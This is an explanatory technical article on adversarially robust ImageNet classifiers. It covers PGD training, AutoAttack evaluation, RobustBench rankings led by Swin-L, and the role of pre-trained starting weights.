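# Pre-trained starting weights and the comparison of adversarial robustness across ImageNet architectures

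## How adversarial robustness is trained and measured on ImageNet

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change to the picture can make a neural network return the wrong label, even when a person would see no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the right label despite such changes. Much of the research uses small, low-resolution pictures. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a harder test. Its common form, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The larger ImageNet-21k has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, and researchers often pre-train a network on it before training on ImageNet-1k.

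Two percentages describe each network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack, which may change each image only within a stated limit. A network with high clean accuracy can have no robust accuracy. For example, the public ranking introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) includes an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

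Networks trained against attacks do far better, and Swin transformers hold the top places in the ImageNet ranking. But many of the ranked networks began that training with weights that already worked well on ordinary images, while others began with random weights. A high rank may therefore reflect the network's design, its starting weights, or both.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model defines which changes to an image an attacker may make. The usual one for ImageNet lets each colour value change by at most 4/255. Researchers write this as a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value.

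A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Suppose a pixel has the values 120, 64 and 2, and the attacker may change each by at most 4. Red can then range from 116 to 124 and green from 60 to 68, but blue only from 0 to 6, because no value can fall below zero. Networks usually work with these numbers divided by 255, so red starts at 0.471 and can end anywhere between 0.455 and 0.486.

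The limit applies separately to each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the attacker can change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage. A change this small to one pixel alone would not fool a network. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. The standard threat model also assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the network, including its weights.

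### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that procedure. Their objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

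θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, ε for the limit (4/255), L for the loss and E for the average over images. The inner part of the expression is the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause. Training aims to find the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over all the images, as small as possible. If this average were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those images.

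Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs: it raises the loss in small steps. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack usually begins at a random point within the limit, so the red value of 120 might start at 121.5. With the weights held fixed, the attack computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each colour value increases. If the gradient for this red value is −0.003, lowering red raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the minus sign and discards the size, which makes sense under an ℓ∞ limit because each value can change by the full limit regardless of how much the others change. The red value then moves down by the step size α, say 3 units, to 118.5. If the next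 gradient is also negative, the value moves to 115.5, which is below the permitted minimum of 116, so the projection Π returns it to 116. Each step applies this procedure to all 150,528 values at once.

After a few such steps, the training procedure updates the weights once, using the altered image as an ordinary training image. It then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Each attack step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with two attack steps takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses two steps, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and images of 224 by 224 pixels.

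To test whether a local search like this is good enough, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. This is decent evidence, but it comes from small images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10) and cannot rule out a rare, isolated point with much higher loss. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, which is one reason to compare robust networks at similar sizes.

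### AutoAttack

A successful attack proves that a network fails on an image, but the network may still be vulnerable on images where the attack doesn't succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a vulnerable network look robust.

Plain PGD often proved to be a weak attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced much of the problem to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. Croce and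 Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune, to address these problems.

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps twice the size of the limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with the difference of logits ratio loss. This second loss is minus the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 8, 6 and 3, where 8 belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(8 − 6)/(8 − 3), or −0.4. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the loss unchanged, so a model can't appear robust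 just by inflating its scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and repeats the attack for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

The FAB attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it to another class, and succeeds if that change is within the allowed limit. It also targets nine classes in turn, because the untargeted version needs gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified, using up to 5,000 queries per image. This makes it a useful check on networks whose gradients are uninformative.

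The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran them on 49 deterministic networks from published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. In 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a reported robust accuracy of 33.38%, they measured 31.0% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 27.7% under Auto-PGD with the targeted loss, 28.4% under FAB, 46.8% under Square Attack and 27.6% under all four combined. The targeted attack alone came within 0.1 percentage points of the combined result, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be the strongest on this network.

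### The RobustBench test and its rules

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on other people's networks and publishes the results. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field but criticises it for lacking ordinary baselines. The criticism is fair for most purposes, since a single ordinary ResNet-50 is a poor baseline for a list of large transformers.

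Running AutoAttack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so RobustBench tests every network on the same random sample of 5,000. Each image counts for 0.02 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, although part of this error cancels when two networks are compared on the same images. The randomness in AutoAttack itself matters much less. *RobustBench* reports four runs on a ResNet-18, with a mean robust accuracy of 25.31% and a standard deviation of 0.01 points.

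RobustBench lets each network's designers choose how to resize and crop the images and what resolution to use, but it keeps the perturbation limit at 4/255 for every network. An attacker can therefore alter more values in a larger input, each by up to 4/255.

Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. A network that first rounds its input to coarse steps, for example, would defeat gradient-based attacks without necessarily being any harder to fool.
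- The same image must always give the same output. Random components make the gradients noisy, and they blur what "correctly classified" means.
- The network must not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or very expensive.

These conditions shut out some honest defences as well as the illusory ones, and Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the ranking. Their reason is that no standard test yet works reliably for the excluded kinds. An entry also needs a public paper, and its authors must share the weights with the organisers, at least privately. (An entry without weights can appear for a time, marked as unverified.)

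AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so the software raises a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attack that doesn't use gradients should find few adversarial examples that the others missed. The rule was added because of a CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks, and the ranking then shows the lower result.

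These rules cover how a network computes its answer and how RobustBench tests it, but not its size, training recipe or starting weights. The ranking highlights the use of extra training data, which Croce and colleagues regard as a clear advantage, but it does not control for such factors.

### Four architectures, one image

The networks in the ranking differ in how they divide an image and how they pass information between its parts. Following one 224×224-pixel image through each network helps show these differences.

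The vision transformer (ViT) has the simplest design. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 colour values, which one linear step turns into a vector called a token. The network adds information about each patch's position, plus one extra token that is later used to predict the label. The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention compares every token with every other token and mixes information between them, giving more weight to pairs that match well. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. ViT is called isotropic because the grid size and the vector length stay the same from the first block to the last.

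Comparing all tokens with each other takes much more computation on a finer grid, since doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer grid but limits which tokens are compared. It begins with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so the same image becomes 56 by 56, or 3,136, tokens. Attention across all of them would take nearly ten million comparisons. Swin instead divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 tokens and computes attention only within each window, which takes about 154,000 comparisons. Because fixed windows would prevent comparisons across their edges, Swin shifts the windows by three tokens down and across in every second block, so that some tokens from neighboring windows fall in the same window.

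Between stages, Swin merges each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring tokens into one and doubles the length of the vectors. The grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 28 by 28, then 14 by 14, and finally 7 by 7, where a single window covers the whole image. Early stages handle fine local detail, while late stages handle the whole image. Architectures that lower resolution in stages like this are called hierarchical. ResNet and other convolutional networks had worked this way for years.

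ConvNeXt has the same stages as Swin but uses convolutions instead of attention. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) started from a ResNet-50 and changed it piece by piece until it resembled Swin. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights over the image and applies the same weights everywhere. In ConvNeXt the grid is 7 by 7, the same size as Swin's window, and it works on each channel (each entry of the vectors) separately. Our image again becomes 56 by 56 positions, then shrinks to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. The main difference from Swin is that attention computes new mixing weights for each image, while a convolution uses the same weights for every image.

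The ConvNeXt experiments also show that a gap between two architectures can have several causes. Liu, Mao and colleagues first trained an unmodified ResNet-50 with the longer schedule and heavier augmentation used for transformers, which raised its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They also built an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps its feature maps at 14 by 14 throughout, and it roughly matched ViT in clean accuracy. Whether a network reduces resolution in stages is thus a separate choice from whether it uses convolution or attention, and a comparison of Swin with ViT changes more than one thing at a time.

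XCiT (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) is harder to classify because it is a transformer with a good deal of convolution in it. It keeps ViT's constant 14 by 14 grid, so the design is isotropic, but its attention compares channels instead of patches. In the medium-sized version, each vector has 512 channels in eight groups, so the network computes eight 64 by 64 tables, whatever the size of the image. This attention moves information between patches only indirectly, so each block adds two 3 by 3 convolutions that mix neighbouring patches.

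At comparable sizes the four look like this, with figures from the papers above:

| Network | Grid | Channels | Blocks | Weights | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 14×14 throughout | 768 | 12 | 87 million | 17.6 |
| XCiT-M24 | 14×14 throughout | 512 | 24 | 84 million | 16.2 |
| Swin-B | 56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 2, 2, 18, 2 | 88 million | 15.4 |
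| ConvNeXt-B | 56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 3, 3, 27, 3 | 89 million | 15.4 |

The letters T, S, B and L after a model's name mean tiny, small, base and large. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L each have just under 200 million weights.

### The convolutional stem and the starting weights

A network's stem turns pixels into the first grid of features. ViT's stem does this in one step, converting each 16 by 16 pixel patch into a token, with no overlap between neighbouring patches. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) proposed a convolutional stem, which uses a few small convolutions to reduce the image step by step. The modified ViT has one fewer transformer block, to keep the amount of computation the same.

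Singh and colleagues use such stems in their robust networks. Their version for ViT has four convolutions, each of which halves the resolution, so a 224 × 224 image is reduced to the same 14 × 14 grid that ViT's original stem produces in one step. ConvNeXt's patches are only 4 pixels wide, so two convolutions are enough. The change adds very little to the size of either network. XCiT has a convolutional stem by default, and when El-Nouby and colleagues replaced it with ViT's single linear step, the clean accuracy of a small XCiT fell from 82.0% to 81.1%. A model listed in a ranking as "ViT-B + ConvStem" is slightly different from the ViT-B of the original paper.

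A network of any architecture can start adversarial training from random weights or from a checkpoint, meaning weights saved from earlier training. The choice may matter because adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimisation problem in which runs can fail completely. Singh and colleagues argue that the early stages are much easier for a network that already classifies ordinary images well.

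## How Swin transformers reached the top of the ImageNet ranking

Swin-L networks hold the first three places in RobustBench's ImageNet table. In 2022 the table contained no transformers, and its best network, a wide ResNet, had a robust accuracy of 38.14%. The first Swin-L, from early 2023, reached 59.56%. In between, researchers moved from ResNets to newer architectures, nearly tripled the number of weights, trained for longer with heavier augmentation, and in some cases began from pre-trained weights.

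### From ResNets to Swin-L

The best score at 4/255 rose in four steps, each dated here by when its paper or software first appeared. The last step comes from *MIMIR* (Xu and colleagues), a pre-training method.

| Date | Network | Weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | ResNet-50 | 26 million | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 38.14% |
| September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 47.60% |
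| February 2023 | Swin-L | 197 million | 59.56% |
| December 2023 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 197 million | 59.68% |

The WideResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with wider layers inside its blocks. Salman and colleagues trained it for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), along with an ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 34.96%. The WideResNet kept first place for two years, with little competition. In 2022 RobustBench listed only five adversarially trained networks for ImageNet, all of them ResNets.

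*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2022) set the next record by applying adversarial training to three sizes of XCiT. The largest, XCiT-L12, scored 47.60%. But the smallest, XCiT-S12, scored 41.78% with about as many weights as a ResNet-50, so size alone can't explain the improvement over the WideResNet.

Swin was not yet ahead in 2022. *EasyRobust* (2025) describes a software toolkit that includes an adversarially trained Swin with 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. The toolkit's release notes identify the model as a Swin-B from September 2022 and call it the state of the art, although XCiT-L12 scored slightly higher that month. RobustBench's table doesn't include this Swin-B. Another Swin-B from 2022, in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo and colleagues, 2022), scored much lower, at 38.30%, barely above the WideResNet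 of 2020.

A few months later, a third Swin-B scored 56.16%. All three have the same architecture and about 88 million weights, yet the best scored nearly 18 points higher than the worst. Something other than the architecture must explain most of that difference.

### The training behind the 2023 results

The third Swin-B and the first Swin-L both come from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They compared 55 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models that they adversarially trained themselves.

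Their attacker takes three PGD steps per image, each two thirds of the 4/255 limit, so training costs about four times as much computation as ordinary training. The transformers and ConvNeXts trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) when they started without pre-trained weights. The recipe combines several techniques that were already common in ordinary training:

- RandAugment applies random transformations, such as a shear or a change of contrast.
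- Mixup blends two training images, and their labels in the same proportion.
- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability, here 10%, from the correct class to the others.
- Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average as the final network.

To measure what each technique contributes, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a series of Swin-S networks, each with about 50 million weights. Without any of the four techniques, Swin-S had a robust accuracy of 48.7% on a sample of 1,000 images. Adding RandAugment raised this to 49.7%, then Mixup to 54.9%, label smoothing to 55.4% and weight averaging to 55.6%. Most of the improvement came from Mixup. They argue that adversarial training easily overfits to the attacks used in training, and that more varied images reduce this. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, lowered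 robust accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7% at the strongest setting they tried.

Network size made about as much difference as the recipe. With the full recipe, Swin-S scored 55.6%, Swin-B 57.3% and Swin-L 62.3% on the same 1,000 images. The final Swin-L scored 13.6 points more than the plain Swin-S. The recipe accounts for 6.9 of those points and the larger network for at most 6.7, since some of that gain may come from Swin-L starting from a different kind of checkpoint. The XCiT-L from RobustBench scored 49.6% on these images, about a point more than the plain Swin-S and six points less than the Swin-S with the full recipe. Much of Swin's lead over XCiT in the ranking could therefore come from the recipe.

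The comparison with ResNets has a similar problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues judged some of the techniques unsuitable for ResNets, and trained the ResNets with a different optimiser for only 95 epochs. Their ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, while the older ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues scored 36.9% on the same images. The ResNet-50 and Swin-S in this study, which scored more than 20 points apart, therefore differ in training recipe as well as architecture.

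### The leading entries

RobustBench distributes its table with its software. Version 1.1.1 on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists 30 ImageNet networks, the newest from a September 2024 paper. According to *RobustBench*, the full ranking has a few more, which are missing from the downloadable collection because the organisers have not yet added them or because their authors object.

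Some of the leading entries modify or combine networks that others had trained. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) changes a finished network's internal signals, and *MixedNUTS* (Bai and colleagues, 2024) combines the outputs of two networks. The top twelve are:

| Rank | Network | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
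| 3 | Swin-L, modified | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXt V2-L and Swin-L, combined | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 6 | ConvNeXt-L, modified | MeanSparse | 77.92% | 58.22% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 8 | Swin-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 75.90% | 56.14% |
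| 10 | Swin-B | MIMIR | 76.62% | 55.90% |
| 11 | ConvNeXt-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 76.02% | 55.82% |
| 12 | ViT-B + ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 76.30% | 54.66% |

The first two Swin-L networks differ by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images. *RobustBench* warns that scores can vary slightly with software package versions, so this order means very little. The best score in the table rose 12 points from XCiT-L12 to the first Swin-L and has hardly moved since.

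Swin's lead over ConvNeXt is also small. The best evidence comes from the networks of Liu, Dong and colleagues, who trained both architectures with the same basic settings. Swin-L is 1.08 points (54 images) ahead of ConvNeXt-L, and Swin-B is 0.34 points (17 images) ahead of ConvNeXt-B. On the smaller sample of 1,000 images in their own paper, the leads were 2.2 and 0.5 points, so Swin-L's lead roughly halved when RobustBench tested more images. Since ConvNeXt is hierarchical like Swin but uses no attention, the two architectures' position at the top of the ranking might owe more to hierarchical design than to attention, although that would need a separate test.

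Neither Swin nor ConvNeXt is clearly ahead at the base size. The ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem is one image behind the better Swin-B and twelve images ahead of the MIMIR Swin-B. A Swin-L does not always rank high. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) replaced adversarial training with a method that needs less compute and penalises large gradients on unaltered images. Its Swin-L ranks thirteenth with 53.82%, below a ViT-B with under half as many weights.

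The table can't show how well an isotropic network of Swin-L's size would do, because it has none. Its largest isotropic entry, XCiT-L12, has about half as many weights, and Liu, Dong and colleagues trained no ViT-L against attacks. Swin leads this table, but much larger efforts outside it have gone well past Swin-L's robust accuracy on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reached 71.0% with a network of one billion weights, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack.

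### Two entries built from finished networks

The top six entries use only three adversarially trained networks: the MIMIR Swin-L, and the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues. The other three entries, from MeanSparse and MixedNUTS, reuse the last two networks, so their high ranks are not independent evidence that Swin is a good architecture for robustness.

MeanSparse rests on the idea that an attack works partly by nudging many of a network's internal signals a little. It first measures the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each channel over the training images. It then adds the following step beside the network's activation functions:

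x becomes μ if |x − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise stays as it is.

The number α sets the width of the band. If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and α is 0.2, any value between 0.30 and 0.50 becomes 0.40, while a value of 0.90 does not change. When an attacker moves a signal from 0.42 to 0.47, the next layer still receives 0.40. Small variations around the mean matter little for ordinary images, so the network loses almost no clean accuracy (0.12 points for Swin-L).

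*MeanSparse* originally reported a robust accuracy of 59.64% for the modified Swin-L, which would have put it four images ahead of the unmodified one. RobustBench now lists it at 58.92%, below the unmodified network, probably because the original test was too weak for this kind of network. Inside the band the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information about how to push the signal out. Square Attack avoids this problem but is usually much weaker. An attacker who knows about the added step can get round it by computing the output with the real network but computing the gradient as if the step let every signal through unchanged. Such an attack could explain the lower score.

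The same pattern holds for all six MeanSparse networks in RobustBench's tables, two for ImageNet and four for the smaller CIFAR datasets. Each scores between 0.26 and 2.13 points below the network it was made from. These scores show no sign that MeanSparse makes an already robust network more robust.

MixedNUTS aims instead to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. It combines the robust Swin-L, without further training, with an ordinary ConvNeXt V2-L, which is more accurate on unaltered images but easy to fool. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the two networks give each class.

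Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4, and an attack makes the ordinary network assign probability 1 to a wrong class. If the robust network gives the correct class 0.85 and that wrong class 0.05, the weighted averages are 0.51 and 0.43, and the combined answer is correct. If the robust network gives them 0.50 and 0.20, the averages are 0.30 and 0.52, and the attack succeeds. The combined answer is correct here whenever the robust network's margin between the two classes exceeds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

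The robust network therefore needs to have high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong, so that the ordinary network can correct its mistakes. Robust networks already tend to do this, even under attack, and MixedNUTS strengthens the tendency by reshaping the Swin-L's output scores before averaging. Compared with the Swin-L alone, the combination gains 2.56 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.06 points of robust accuracy. Many users would accept that trade, but the table ranks networks by robust accuracy, so the combination falls to fourth place.

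### Where the leading networks started

The record for each RobustBench submission, as documented on PyPI, has no field for starting weights. Readers have to look for this information in each network's paper or code, where it is incomplete for the leading networks.

The two MIMIR networks started from self-supervised checkpoints, since MIMIR first trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. Singh, Croce and Hein started from clean checkpoints, meaning weights from ordinary training, and also used heavy augmentation and longer training. MeanSparse only modifies finished networks, so its entries have no starting weights of their own. The robust half of MixedNUTS has the same starting weights as the Swin-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues.

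That leaves the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues, on which much of the top of the table depends. They conclude that clean ImageNet-21k checkpoints let them reach state-of-the-art robustness with a larger model and an acceptable amount of computation. In their tests, a Swin-B that started from such a checkpoint was about as robust after 100 epochs as one trained from scratch for 300. Skipping 200 epochs of adversarial training would be a strong reason to use a checkpoint for a network more than twice the size.

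But the paper doesn't name the larger model or say which weights Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L started from. The code's documentation doesn't include this information either. The only example in *Robust Training for Image Classification*, the training guide from the same research group (THU-ML), is a ResNet-50.

For Swin-L, the indirect evidence is fairly good. It is the most robust network in the study, so it best fits the remark about a larger model with state-of-the-art robustness. The standard clean weights for Swin-L also come from the larger dataset. Lucid's *Swin-Large*, a model card for a converted copy of these weights, describes pre-training on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k) followed by training on ImageNet-1k. The only ordinary Swin-L that Liu, Dong and colleagues list in their benchmark was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. If their robust Swin-L began from a standard clean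 checkpoint, that checkpoint was almost certainly pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

It is less clear which weights ConvNeXt-L started from. The same list includes one ordinary ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pre-training and one without, and training could have started from either of these or from random weights. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L provide the closest thing in the table to a fair comparison of attention and convolution at this size, but they may have started from different kinds of weights.

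The Swin-B in eighth place probably began from random weights. In their main results, Liu, Dong and colleagues report 76.6% clean accuracy and 57.3% robust accuracy for Swin-B, the same figures they give elsewhere for a Swin-B trained from scratch. The version that began from ImageNet-21k weights has 77.5% and 57.4%. If RobustBench received the network from the main results, the 3.4-point gain from Swin-B to Swin-L in the ranking may come from both a larger network and different starting weights.

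But starting from a clean checkpoint trained on a large dataset doesn't guarantee a high place. The example training command in the code for *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* uses a Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-22k. If the Swin-B that Mo and colleagues submitted began from those weights, it was pre-trained on much more data than the one in eighth place but finished almost 18 points behind it.

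## What different starting weights bring to adversarial training

Adversarial training modifies the weights it starts from, so two networks with the same architecture and recipe can end up with different robust accuracy if their starting weights differ. A checkpoint may bring extra images, extra labels, extra computation or earlier exposure to attacks. Many bring several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

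### Six kinds of starting weights

A randomly initialised network starts with no useful features, so adversarial training has to find features that distinguish the 1,000 classes and make those features resistant to attack at the same time.

A clean ImageNet-1k checkpoint comes from ordinary training on the same 1.28 million labelled images that adversarial training uses afterwards, so it adds computation but no new data. Singh and colleagues chose such checkpoints to make better use of ImageNet-1k without enlarging the training set. Their networks with convolutional stems had no published weights, so they gave each stem random weights, copied the rest from the standard network and trained the result on ordinary images for 50 or 100 epochs. This brought each network's clean accuracy to within about a percentage point of the standard version's.

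A clean ImageNet-21k checkpoint has been trained on about 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains, and on many more classes. It has often had a final round of ordinary training on ImageNet-1k, so that its last layer predicts that dataset's 1,000 classes.

A self-supervised checkpoint comes from training on a task that needs no class labels. SimMIM and MIMIR, for example, train a network to fill in hidden parts of images. If those images come from ImageNet-1k, the checkpoint adds computation but no new images or labels. It has no layer for predicting classes, so that layer still starts from random weights.

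An image-text checkpoint comes from training on images paired with written descriptions. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. The original version used about 400 million pairs. Adversarial training then uses only the image network, with a new last layer.

A robust checkpoint has already undergone adversarial training, perhaps on another dataset or with a smaller perturbation limit. Singh and colleagues, for instance, trained networks at 4/255, then for 25 more epochs at 8/255.

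| Starting weights | Images behind them | Labels behind them | Earlier attacks | Earlier computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None | No | None |
| Clean, ImageNet-1k | The same 1.28 million | The same 1,000 classes | No | Often 300 epochs |
| Clean, ImageNet-21k | About 14 million | About 21,000 classes | No | Each epoch equals about 11 on ImageNet-1k |
| Self-supervised | Often the same 1.28 million | None | Usually no | Depends on the method |
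| Image-text (CLIP) | About 400 million | Written descriptions | No | Very large |
| Robust | Depends on the dataset | Usually class labels | Yes | Several passes per image in each epoch |

### Early evidence from small images

Researchers first tested the effect of starting weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. A 2018 study had argued that pre-training on ImageNet mostly saves time, because networks trained from scratch catch up if they train for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted this for ordinary accuracy in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), but found that pre-training had a large effect on robustness.

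In one study, researchers adversarially trained a wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's size, then continued for five epochs on adversarially perturbed CIFAR images. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% when training started from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

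That robust checkpoint had already been trained against attacks, on over a million extra images. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pre-training without attacks gave no substantial robustness, so the extra images alone weren't enough. The overlap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also mattered little. When they removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by only about one point.

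In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a ResNet-50 without extra images, using only the CIFAR-10 training images. They used three self-supervised tasks, each with and without attacks: predicting how far an image had been rotated, putting shuffled pieces back in order, and choosing the right patch to fill a gap.

| Start of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Epochs |
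|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 47.2% | 99 |
| Clean self-supervised checkpoints | 50.4% to 51.0% | 45 to 60 |
| Self-supervised checkpoints trained with attacks | 49.6% to 51.1% | 46 to 50 |

Starting from the clean checkpoints raised accuracy by more than three points and roughly halved the number of epochs. Attacks during pre-training made no consistent difference to the final accuracy, although Chen and colleagues present robust pre-training as their main contribution. They also found that a network with a robust start had 0.00% robust accuracy after ordinary training of the whole network.

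The two studies seem to disagree about whether clean pre-training helps, possibly because their second stages differed in length. Five epochs at a low learning rate might be too few to make clean weights robust, and Chen and colleagues trained for about ten times as long. Both studies used PGD instead of AutoAttack, and neither tested full ImageNet classification. These studies led later researchers to try checkpoints on ImageNet, but their results are weak evidence of how large the gain there should be.

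### Why a checkpoint without robustness can help

Checkpoints trained only on clean images have almost no adversarial robustness to transfer. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked normally trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small ViT whose training recipe needs no data beyond ImageNet-1k. Both had about 77% accuracy on clean images. With a perturbation limit of 0.001, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 17.8% for ResNet-50 and 22.1% for DeiT-S. At the usual limit of 4/255, about 16 times larger, both fell to 0.0%.

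Singh and colleagues attribute the easier start to a clean network's low loss on ordinary images. A randomly initialised network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, so its loss is about −ln 0.001, or 6.9. A trained network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images. If an attack pushes the probability of the correct class down to 0.0001, the loss is 9.2, which is worse than random guessing. The clean network starts with a low loss on the original images but possibly a very high loss on the attacked images it trains on.

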